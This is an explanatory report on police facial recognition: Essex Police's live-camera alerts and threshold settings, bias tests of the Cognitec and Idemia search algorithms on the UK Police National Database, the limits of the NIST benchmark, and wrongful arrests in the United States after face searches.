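Essex stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025, and its documents give two reasons. Jennings links the pause to three false alerts in nine days and also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge results. The force's public summary mentions only the Cambridge results. The pause became widely known in March 2026, after an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) refers to "potential accuracy and bias risks", which would cover both reasons.

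The three false alerts had different causes. On 18 August, the watchlist contained a picture of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected. On 23 August, the picture was of reasonable quality, but the two people looked alike, and the match scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. On 26 August, the picture was a large file showing a missing child in profile, and the false match scored 75.46.

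The laboratory test produced nothing like the last case. None of the test's false alerts scored above 61, but its watchlists consisted of custody photographs, which are normally taken face-on. A force looking for a missing child may have to use whatever picture the family can provide. Raising the threshold to 60 or even 70 would not have prevented this mistake.

Corsight and the force then changed the settings. The system now rejects watchlist pictures in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. The software also tries to match a face in the crowd only if it reaches 60 pixels, up from 50. Both changes should reduce false alerts, but the second gives the software fewer chances to recognise someone at a distance, so the TPIR may have fallen. Corsight says it has also reduced the difference between groups. If these changes are in use, neither study tested the system exactly as Essex now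 runs it.

The force took the conflicting studies to the Essex Data Ethics Committee, an independent body that advises local public services. The committee advised the police not to ignore either study and to bring the two research teams together to find out why the studies differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). It also recommended a plan for regular testing. Essex Police says it adopted the recommendations and used both reports, but its public summary does not explain the difference.

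The studies also seemed to conflict on the threshold. Cambridge suggested a setting below 55, which would find more people and might narrow the difference in detection. The laboratory found that differences in false alerts became significant at 50 and below. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going below 50 except in cases of exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss dangerous offenders more often. He thought 51 was possible, but said that finding 1.7% more people was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in false alerts.

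The second of those numbers appears to come from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 pictures, about 90 times as long as the force's. The length of the list hardly affects the gain in detection, but it does affect the number of extra false alerts. With 2,000 pictures, there would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 faces. In a crowd of 353,000 that included about 200 wanted people, moving from 55 to 51 would therefore find three or four more of them and produce about nine more false alerts.

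Staying at 55 is defensible on those numbers, but they assume that the laboratory's TPIR applies in Essex. If the vans find only half of the people they should, many more may be scoring just under the threshold, and a lower setting could gain much more than 1.7%. The laboratory's criteria would also have allowed a lower setting. For a watchlist of 1,800, the software counts as equitable under those criteria at 50 and even at 45, because the false alert rate for Black women, the worst-affected group, would stay below 1 in 1,000.

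Essex kept the threshold at 55. Essex Police (2026) updated its policy on 2 April, and deployments resumed that month.

### Expected and recorded false alerts

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* summarises a company announcement about the first 22 deployments after the pause. The cameras scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests. The force reported no false alerts.

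For a watchlist of 1,800, the laboratory estimated one false alert per 57,000 faces, which would give about six false alerts. The force's lists were somewhat longer, averaging about 2,230 pictures in the 16 deployments detailed on Essex Police's website, and adjusting for this raises the forecast to about eight. If eight were the right expectation and each alert were independent, the chance of having none would be less than one in a thousand.

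The forecast was probably too high for Essex, where most people are White. It averages over the laboratory's volunteers, more than a quarter of whom were Black, and White volunteers had no false alerts at a threshold of 55. The last forecast in the table applies the laboratory's rates for each group to an invented crowd that is 4% Black, 5% Asian and otherwise White.

| Period | Faces scanned | Forecast from the overall rate | Forecast for a mostly White crowd | False alerts recorded |
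|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 2,586,230 | 50 | 8 | 4 |
| From April 2026 | 353,000 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The adjusted forecasts fit the record well, but this may be partly luck, because the group rates are based on only seven false alerts involving three volunteers. Even if the numbers are rough, a force can get fewer false alerts than a test suggests simply because its crowd differs from the volunteers. The new limits on picture quality may also have reduced false alerts. Zero errors in 353,000 faces would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1 in 118,000.

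The recorded number of incorrect alerts depends on how officers classify alerts. Officers did not intervene after 30 of the 173 alerts, possibly because they lost the person in the crowd, so nobody confirmed who those people were. If a handful of these alerts were wrong, the total would match the laboratory's original forecast. The website also shows one deployment with no incorrect alerts but one "incorrect intervention". An officer may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, or the alert itself may have been false.

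The number of faces is even less certain. Jennings gives 2,586,230 for the 76 deployments before the pause, but the force's website gives "more than 108,000" for the same deployments and the same four false alerts. The false alert rate would be about one per 650,000 faces using the first figure, far below the laboratory's forecast, or one per 27,000 using the second, about twice the forecast.

The larger figure is much more credible. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports 383,356 match attempts in the first 38 deployments, and Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) gives 2.2 million faces for 2024 and 2025. But these counts imply that the later deployments before the pause averaged more than 50,000 faces each, compared with about 10,000 in the earlier ones and 16,000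 since the restart. Summer seaside crowds could explain part of the difference. The system may also have counted some people more than once, which would make the false alert rate look lower than it was.

Two other statements on the website are wrong or doubtful. The website equates a false-alert chance of below 0.2% with less than one in 57,000, but 0.2% is 1 in 500, and 1 in 57,000 is about 0.002%. The 0.2% figure seems to be the rounded result for the laboratory's list of 180,000. The website also attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality pictures, although Jennings describes one as reasonable and another as well above the recommended file size.

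Better records of false alerts would not resolve the difference between 89% and 50.7%. If all 173 alerts since the restart were correct, the cameras missed about 20 people on the watchlist at a TPIR of 89%, or about 170 at 50.7%. The published record would look the same in either case. According to the minutes of an earlier ethics committee meeting, also published by ecda, the force's view is that it cannot determine whom the algorithm missed. That is true of an ordinary deployment, but the force could estimate how many people were missed by repeating the Cambridge experiment with the new settings.

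## Face searches of the UK Police National Database

Since 2014, British police forces have been able to search the custody photographs in their shared Police National Database for a match to an image of an unknown suspect. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that an independent laboratory had found the search software more likely to return wrong faces for some groups than for others. By then, forces had used it for hundreds of thousands of searches.

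### How a search works

According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, the image may come from a security camera, phone, dashcam, doorbell or social media post. The investigating officer sends it to a trained operator, who runs the search. The software scores the face against the stored photographs and lists candidates, most similar first. The operator compares the faces by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigator, who is supposed to check the match again and weigh it against the other evidence.

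The length of the candidate list depends on the threshold and on the maximum number of candidates. A wrong candidate could harm the person whose custody photograph resembles the suspect's image, but does not harm the suspect, whom police still have not identified.

POST reports that the database holds more than 16.5 million facial records and was searched 252,798 times in 2024. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes one successful search, which identified Phillip Thompson, who then admitted burgling 79 properties. Examples like this show that the software can work on real images, but not how often it does.

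### The test of the Cognitec software

The database uses software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the version in use, FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, with still photographs of the volunteers who had walked past the London and Cardiff cameras in 2022. Some were custody-style portraits, and others were selfies, snapshots from an ordinary camera, or smartphone pictures taken as an officer might take them. The laboratory searched for these faces in the same set of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group.

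In 3,513 searches, the database held a different photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked that photograph first in 3,510 of these searches (99.9%). In another 3,914 searches, the testers left the volunteer out of the database, so any candidate the software returned was wrong.

The table shows how the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) changed with the threshold. The TPIR comes from searches for people who were in the database, and the FPIR from searches for people who were not.

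| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

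At 0.80, the differences between White volunteers and the other two groups were far too large to be due to chance. Younger people also had a higher false match rate than older people, at 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The rate for Black women was about 100 times the 0.1% rate for White women, but this ratio is much less certain than the direction of the difference, because the 0.1% seems to represent a single false match in about 800 searches. At 0.70, where every group had many errors, the rate for Black women was about five times that for White women.

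Raising the threshold to 0.85 removed most of the false matches and reduced TPIR by less than two percentage points. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but TPIR differed between ethnic groups. It was 97.9% for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers overall, with a rate of 83.0% for Black men. A strict threshold therefore protects Black people in the database from false matches, but it also makes the software less likely to identify a Black suspect.

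The test pictures were easy by police standards, with faces in focus, entirely in the frame and about 200 pixels between the eyes. For 28 images that had given odd results, the testers also marked the eye positions by hand and reran the search, as a trained operator could. A blurred still from a shop camera would usually score lower against the right person's photograph, so a threshold that lowers TPIR by two points in the test could lower it far more in an investigation. The laboratory says police may need to tune the threshold to the quality of their images.

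### What changes in a database of millions

The real database is about 90 times as large as the test database and contains a different mix of people. Both differences affect the false positive identification rate (FPIR), because most false matches involve someone of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the image.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The laboratory quotes arrest figures for England and Wales in which about 1% of the people arrested were Black women and 13% were White women (counting only Asian, Black and White people). If the national database had the same mix, it would hold about 170,000 photographs of Black women, between five and six times as many as the test did, and about 2.2 million of White women, more than 70 times as many. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR would then rise from 10% to perhaps 40% for Black women, and from 0.1% to about 7%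 for White women. The gap in percentage points would be wider than in the laboratory, but the rate for Black women would be about six times the rate for White women, instead of 100 times.

At that threshold, the test is of very little use for predicting false matches for White men, because it produced none for them and the real database might hold nearly 400 times as many of their photographs. These figures are not forecasts, since they assume that each added photograph carries the same risk and that arrests are a fair guide to what the database contains. They do suggest that the laboratory's ratio of false matches between groups would differ in real searches, and that false matches are likely to be much more common for everyone than the laboratory's overall rates imply.

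The laboratory also weighted its test searches to match arrest numbers and examined the wrong candidates that ranked first. At a threshold of 0.70, about 56% of these candidates were Asian or Black, although only about 18% of the searches were for Asian or Black suspects. With no threshold, 37% of the wrong candidates were Asian or Black. Part of the excess comes from the test database, which contained far more Asian and Black people than a real one would. The laboratory concluded that the mix of suspects could affect the ethnic balance of candidates more than bias in the algorithm did.

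### The threshold that forces rejected

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used documents obtained by the journalism unit Liberty Investigates and the Guardian to reconstruct what police did with the findings. The Home Office had already tested a new search algorithm in 2022, the year after it was introduced. It found that the algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but had more false positives for women than for men and performed differently across racial groups.

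After the laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex.

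The fall from 56% to 14% in searches returning candidates doesn't show how many searches stopped returning the right person. Suppose that police images had been as good as the laboratory's, and that the higher threshold found 92% of the people it should and returned no false matches. About 15% of searches would then have been for someone in the database. At the old threshold, about 41 of every 56 searches with a result would have returned only wrong faces, and raising the threshold would have removed few correct matches.

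The published figures are also consistent with a serious loss of correct matches. If the images were so poor that the higher threshold found only a third of the people it should have, about 42% of searches would have been for someone in the database, and the change would have removed the right face from the results of about 28 of every 100 searches.

Some evidence from Scotland suggests that most of the lost candidates were not useful. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland searched the same database 3,813 times in 2023–24, before the threshold changed, and got 57 positive matches or leads, or 1.5%. If 56% of the Scottish searches returned a candidate, as in the council's documents, only about one in 37 of those produced a match or lead. Scottish officers may not have recorded every success, however, and some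 of the 57 may have been low-scoring matches that a higher threshold would have removed.

Police could have resolved this fairly easily. Forces have files on solved cases in which a search found the offender, and rerunning a sample of those searches at the higher threshold would show how many offenders dropped off the list. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe record complaints about lost leads, not the number of offenders missed. A force that judges searches by the number of leads will prefer a lower threshold, because wrong candidates count as leads until somebody rules them out.

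The forces had a reasonable argument. An alert from a live camera can send an officer towards a passer-by within seconds, whereas a wrong face on a list may take only a moment of an operator's attention. If the operator and the investigator reliably reject the wrong faces, a low threshold finds more offenders with little harm to anyone else. Whether it was right to go back to the old setting therefore depended on how reliable those human checks were.

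The public learned about the bias more than a year later. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, Home Office ministers first heard of it in October 2024 and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published the report in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office had heard about the problem only the week before, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. Without the threshold, outsiders cannot tell which row of the laboratory's table is closest to current practice, or check the Home Office's statement that the bias arises only "in a limited set of circumstances".

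Searches have since become more likely to return a possible match. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, police inspectors reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. A lower threshold could explain the rise from 56%, but so could a larger database, better images or a different way of counting.

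### Whether the human checks work

The Home Office mainly replied that people check the software's results before any arrest. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* reported that police were confident that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public from the bias. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that police would take no further action until trained officers had carefully reviewed the results.

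The National Physical Laboratory's test could neither support nor refute this, because it excluded the operators' judgement. The operators' task is likely to be difficult, because the closest stranger among 16 million photographs will usually look more like the suspect than the closest among 180,000. A very large database also produces more false matches that pass a strict threshold, and volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth, Howard and colleagues caught a smaller share of false matches when the threshold was stricter. The laboratory's volunteers included identical twins whose photographs scored as high against each other as two pictures of the same person normally do.

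An investigator's agreement that the two faces look alike also adds less than it seems to, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance. Evidence that the candidate was near the scene, or had some other link to the crime, is much more useful because it doesn't depend on how the faces look. The safeguard therefore relies on investigators knowing that a match is only a reason to look for such evidence.

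The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to examine these searches. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account. Others knew this but did not always make enough further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action".

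Some users also uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. The laboratory's photographs included hardly any like these, so its 99.9% figure does not apply to such searches. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which leaves the people in them at risk of a false match.

In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search relevant databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Following this advice will solve some crimes that police would otherwise have abandoned. It will probably also add searches that use poor images or look for suspects who have never been in custody, and these searches lower the share of candidates who are the right person. The more widely police follow the advice, the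 more they rely on checks that the inspectors later found inadequate.

The inspection disproves the Home Office's reply if that reply means that careful review always comes before action. It is much weaker evidence about how often review fails, because "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are not rates. Even a low rate would matter at this volume. If 74% of the year's 291,341 searches returned a possible match, about 216,000 did. If police then took an unjustified step against someone in one in a thousand of those cases, they would affect more than 200 people a year.

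The inspectors also said that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This matches the laboratory's test results, but the inspectors may have been relying on those results rather than counting errors themselves. If so, nobody has yet measured the bias in real searches.

### Wrongful arrests

The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament in a written answer that the inspectors would look at whether there had been, or were likely to have been, any wrongful arrests (*Police*, Jones 2026). The inspectors warned that the weaknesses they found could lead to people being wrongly identified or arrested. Neither Bot Mutiny nor CaraComp reports how many people, if any, were arrested by mistake.

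According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025. This is weak reassurance, because an error is counted only if the force discovers that it arrested the wrong person, traces the arrest to a face search and reports it. According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that police did not always log their use of the technology. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that people could become suspects without finding out why. Someone whom police questioned and released might not know that they had used a face search, and Wilding and Boffey found no count of such people. In the United States, there are several documented wrongful arrests after face searches, many of which became known through lawsuits.

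Poor records also make it impossible to say whether the bias found in the laboratory has affected arrests. Police would need to record each candidate's ethnic group, the operator's decision, what the investigator did next and whether the candidate turned out to be the right person. They could also use these records to calculate the precision of the searches. The closest existing British figure is the Scottish count.

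### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia and expected to bring it into use during 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs as the Cognitec software. The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, it found everyone it should have and returned no false matches, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

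A perfect score doesn't show how much harder the task could become before errors appeared. With no false matches in 3,914 searches, the true FPIR on this task could be as high as about 0.08%, even if every search were independent. In a database 90 times as large, that upper limit would mean a false match in about 7% of searches. The real rate may be far lower, but showing that would require a harder test.

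The laboratory also tested the new algorithm at a threshold low enough to give an overall false positive identification rate of 5%. It found significant differences between age groups, but none between ethnic groups or between men and women. The Cognitec software had shown very large ethnic differences at an overall rate of only 2.7%. This is good evidence that the new algorithm is fairer as well as more accurate, because the comparison uses a setting at which the new algorithm makes mistakes.

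At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the Idemia software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. Poor images could produce a similar gap at a lower threshold, because they reduce the scores of correct matches. The Home Office's statement that the new algorithm has "no statistically significant bias" is therefore accurate for clear photographs within the recommended threshold range, but not for every setting.

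Forces will again have to choose a threshold for images worse than those in the test. If the recommended range returns few candidates from blurred security footage, they will have the same reason to lower the threshold as they had in 2024. Below that range, the new algorithm would probably still produce fewer false matches than the old one, but the laboratory's finding of equal treatment would no longer apply.

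## Face searches and wrongful arrests in the United States

British forces have reported no wrongful arrests from searches of their national database, although their records probably wouldn't reveal one. In the United States, lawsuits and defence lawyers have exposed more than a dozen arrests of the wrong person after a face search. American police can choose software that makes very few mistakes in the best-known face recognition benchmark. Either the software is less accurate than its benchmark results suggest, or the mistakes happen at steps the benchmark doesn't cover.

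### What the NIST benchmark measures

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms on two tasks. In one-to-one tests, the software decides whether two pictures show the same person, as a passport gate does. In one-to-many tests, it searches a database for the person in a picture, as in a police search. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collection behind NIST's one-to-many tests contains 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people.

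The error rates in a one-to-many test depend on the number of people in the database, the number of candidates the software may return, and the score threshold. A search succeeds if the right person is among the candidates and scores above the threshold. With no threshold, every search returns somebody, even if the person being searched for isn't in the database.

Current algorithms do very well in tests that use a threshold. Ritchie and Gray report in *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* that each of the 16 leading algorithms misses fewer than 1% of the people it should find when the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is held at 0.3%. NIST does test searches for people who are absent from the database, since the FPIR can only be calculated from those searches.

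The 0.3% applies only to a police force that uses an equally strict threshold. Suppose detectives run 1,000 searches and the culprit is in the database in 300 of them. With the strict threshold, the software would return about 297 correct faces and two wrong ones. If the detectives instead looked at the top candidate in every search, the same algorithm would show them about 297 correct faces and 703 wrong ones. Even a perfect algorithm would put a stranger at the top of the list in the 700 searches where the culprit is not in the database.

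One-to-one error rates can also mislead when applied to database searches. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) quotes a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition, against 0.1% for fingerprint examiners and about 1% for firearms examiners. The face recognition figure comes from NIST's one-to-one tests, so it means one false match per million pairs of pictures. A search of 49 million photographs compares the searched face with every one of them, and at that rate it would return about 49 wrong faces.

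### Whether the test resembles police work

In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute object to how police and vendors use the benchmark. They accept that it is valuable for tracking progress, but argue that a reported accuracy of up to 99.95% is weak evidence of how well the software works on surveillance images. Webcam pictures make up 14% of the test images, and most of the rest are mugshots. Neither kind reproduces the blur, bad angles and partly covered faces in footage from a shop or a street.

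They also consider the test databases too small. NIST's mugshot test covers up to 12 million people, while some police searches cover hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. The effect depends on the size of the database. If the FPIR grows in proportion to the number of people, going from 12 million to 49 million would raise it from 0.3% to a little over 1%, and a slightly higher threshold would bring it back down. Clearview AI, which collects pictures from the web, advertises more than 70 billion images. At the threshold that gives 0.3% in the benchmark, the same scaling implies about 17 wrong faces per search. The real number would be lower because many of the images show the same people, but the benchmark result would still be of little use.

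The third objection is that test collections may not represent everyone police search for. Ritchie and Gray reply that the leading algorithms now have false positive rates below 0.5% for non-white faces in NIST's tests, only slightly higher than for white faces. That is a large improvement on older software. But these rates depend on the chosen threshold, and the British tests of Cognitec's software showed that ethnic differences can grow much larger when police choose a lower one.

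Ritchie and Gray reply more broadly that people are much worse at the same task. In two standard tests, volunteers deciding whether two pictures showed the same person were wrong up to 32.5% and 34% of the time. This is a good reason to prefer software to a detective leafing through mugshots, but a poor reason to expect few wrongful arrests. Police use the software to choose the faces that people then judge, and those faces are unusually hard to tell apart.

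Cuellar and colleagues tested how image quality affects face searches. They generated about 50,000 synthetic faces and repeatedly drew databases of 167, matched to the US population by sex and race. They ran 167 searches on each database, about half of them for faces not in it. They varied the contrast, brightness, motion blur, resolution and angle of the search images. The searches used an open-source algorithm with the threshold its developers recommend.

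Blur and low resolution made the software miss many more true matches. False matches were most common near the original image quality and mostly became rarer as quality fell, although low contrast and high brightness could also cause them. The decline makes sense with a fixed score threshold, since a degraded picture scores lower against everyone, including strangers. Black women had the most false matches. As quality fell, the differences between groups narrowed for false matches but widened for missed matches.

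Poor images should therefore mostly cause police to miss correct matches, provided that they ignore candidates who score below the threshold. If they take the top candidate whatever the score, a poor image can move the right person down the list and put a stranger first. The experiment cannot show how often that happens in practice, because its database of 167 synthetic faces contains few close resemblances. The experiment also made the software process images in which it could not detect a face, which probably raised the number of misses.

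### When the culprit is not in the database

A detective who sees a convincing top candidate cannot easily tell whether the person in the search image is in the database. Bhatta and colleagues call the similarity score alone unreliable for this, because the best threshold changes with the database and the images. They propose checking how highly the candidate's other photographs rank. These should also be near the top if the candidate is the person in the search image, but much lower if the match is due to an accidental likeness in expression, beard or lighting. In one of their tests with good images, when another photograph of the top candidate ranked second, the person in the search image was in the database about 85% of the time.

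With modern algorithms, the method still worked on blurred and low-resolution images, so police could probably benefit somewhat from it. But the full version needs four photographs of the candidate, and NIST's collection averages about two per person. In most cases a human reviewer will still decide, and then perhaps a witness.

In the experiment with 801 volunteers described earlier, Edakoth and colleagues asked each person to review 12 pairs of faces and decide whether each pair showed the same person. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as similar. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of these pairs when they had passed only a loose threshold, and 21% when they had passed a strict one. They also rejected a third of the pairs that did show the same person.

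A strict threshold is still much safer overall. Moving from the loosest setting in the experiment to the strictest removes about 99% of the algorithm's false matches. Reviewers then accept two and a half times as large a share of the remaining false matches, so they provide less protection than a force expected. Even so, the number of false matches that get past both checks falls by a factor of about 40.

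Trained examiners probably do better than untrained volunteers, but they still make many mistakes. In an older experiment, professional examiners looked at the eight most similar faces from a passport database of more than a million pictures and found the right person about 70% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, newer software made this task harder because the strangers on its lists looked more like the person being sought.

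**Witnesses.** *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) includes both of those results in its review of earlier work, then tests the next step, when a witness views a photo lineup. In a typical American photo lineup, the witness sees the suspect and five "fillers", people police know to be innocent. Nobody gets arrested if the witness picks a filler, but if the witness picks the suspect, police may treat that as confirmation, even though the suspect may be in the lineup only because software found a face like the culprit's.

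The researchers recruited 104 students and used booking photographs of Black men. Each student first learned a man's face by sorting pictures of him from pictures of other people, which took between one and five minutes. After a short break, the student looked at six photographs one at a time and said whether each was the man. Some lineups contained him. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger an algorithm could find in a collection of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The other five photographs in each man's lineups stayed the same.

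| Person in the suspect's place | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Closest stranger among 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Closest stranger among 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Closest stranger among 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

A lineup is fair to an innocent suspect if a witness is no more likely to pick him than any one filler. Students picked the stranger about 1.3 times as often as the average filler with the two smaller collections and 2.4 times as often with the largest, so the search itself had made the lineup unfair.

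The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The 20.2% figure comes from 21 wrong choices involving only six strangers, so one or two very close lookalikes could have raised it considerably. The largest collection also came from a later release of the photographs, and the researchers replaced two of the eight men partway through. These changes may have affected the results, because the strangers' similarity scores rose more when the collection grew about fivefold, from 5,000 to 24,000 photographs, than when it grew tenfold, from 500 to 5,000.

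The researchers have weaker evidence for their claim that larger databases also made students more confident in their mistakes. Students who picked somebody gave an average confidence of 6.2 out of 10 with the largest database, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. The difference between the largest and smallest was not statistically significant, and the averages include students who picked fillers.

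The main result is still plausible, since a larger database should contain closer lookalikes, and real databases hold far more than 24,000 pictures. The students also had a close look at the man's face a minute before the lineup, whereas a robbery victim may have seen the robber for a few seconds, weeks earlier.

The table below combines these results for the 1,000 searches described earlier, in which the culprit was in the database 300 times and police used no threshold. We assume that reviewers behave like the volunteers at the strict setting and that witnesses behave like the students with the largest collection.

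| Stage | Right person | Innocent person | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top candidate from the software | 297 | 703 | about 7 in 10 |
| Reviewer accepts the match | 199 | 148 | about 4 in 10 |
| Witness picks the face | 109 | 30 | about 1 in 5 |

This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast. The 300 is invented, trained reviewers may reject more strangers, and many cases never reach a lineup. The experimenters also chose the hardest pairs of faces they could find at each setting. On the other hand, the calculation treats the two human checks as independent, whereas a stranger who fools the reviewer is more likely to fool the witness too. The calculation shows that an algorithm with a 1% miss rate can be part of a process in which a fifth of the people identified are innocent, even though each human check removes most of the mistakes that reach it.

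The American Psychological Association's guidelines recommend that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone before putting that person in a lineup. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 applies this principle to face searches. It bars police from putting someone in a lineup unless something besides the software's match suggests that the person committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

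### Three arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over a theft from a shop. Michigan State Police had searched about 49 million photographs for a match to a face in the shop's surveillance video. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the one it had ranked ninth, an outdated driving licence photograph of Williams. Police put the photograph in a lineup and a witness picked it. According to Canmetin and colleagues, police later admitted that the poor surveillance image had caused the mistake.

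Apart from the problem with the image, the search returned 243 faces, and almost all of them had to be innocent people, even if the thief was on the list. The software also rated eight other pictures as closer to the thief than the one of Williams, so it was the examiner who chose to pursue him. NIST's error rates at a strict threshold don't apply to a search like this, because with such a threshold the software would probably have returned nobody.

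Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff after a carjacking. A face search had returned an old booking photograph of her. Police then built the lineup with an old driving licence picture, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but she later lost a lawsuit against the police.

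The third case shows that the problem did not end with older software. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over an act of public lewdness in Manhattan, after a face search and a witness's identification. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* quotes him as saying that police were looking for a man 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. Police held him for two days. His lawyer says prosecutors continued the case after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

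Woodruff's pregnancy and the eight-inch height difference between Trevis Williams and the suspect were much better evidence than the facial resemblance. A careful investigator could have ruled out either of them without knowing anything about error rates. The consequences of missing such evidence vary greatly. A Tennessee woman spent 108 days in jail after a face match in Fargo, North Dakota, according to the headline of CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) companion article.

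### How many people police have wrongly arrested

Published counts range from seven to more than a dozen, and not all of them measure the same thing. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reported in 2024 that it knew of at least seven confirmed misidentifications nationwide, six of which involved Black people. By 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union had listed more than a dozen wrongful arrests. Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom police arrested after a witness wrongly picked them from a lineup. New York's Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, says it alone has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years.

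The lists differ partly because of their dates and partly because of their definitions. Not every misidentification leads to an arrest, and an organisation that requires a court record will count fewer cases than one that relies on its own clients' files. The lists also overlap to an unknown extent, so adding them together would count some people twice.

The Legal Aid figure is the best reason to think that the national lists are far too short. It comes from one organisation in a city with about a fortieth of the country's population. If people elsewhere faced the same risk, there would have been nearly 300 cases nationally over the same five years. Police in New York may search more faces than police in most places, so this estimate is rough. Cuellar and colleagues report that at least 3,750 state and local agencies use the technology.

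Most wrongful arrests from face searches would be hard to find. Cuellar and colleagues point out that police often do not tell defendants or their lawyers that a case began with a face search. An innocent person with a weak alibi might also plead guilty to a minor charge, and the match would then appear correct.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts, because there is no national total of searches or of arrests that followed them. The known cases are few compared with the number of searches, but this doesn't show that wrongful arrests are rare, because many may never come to light.

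### The New York inspector's findings

On 17 November 2026, the independent office that inspects New York City's police department published a report on the department's use of face recognition. The inspectors found the department largely in compliance with a 2020 city law on disclosing surveillance technology, according to The Chief, but also found weaknesses in its training, oversight and record keeping.

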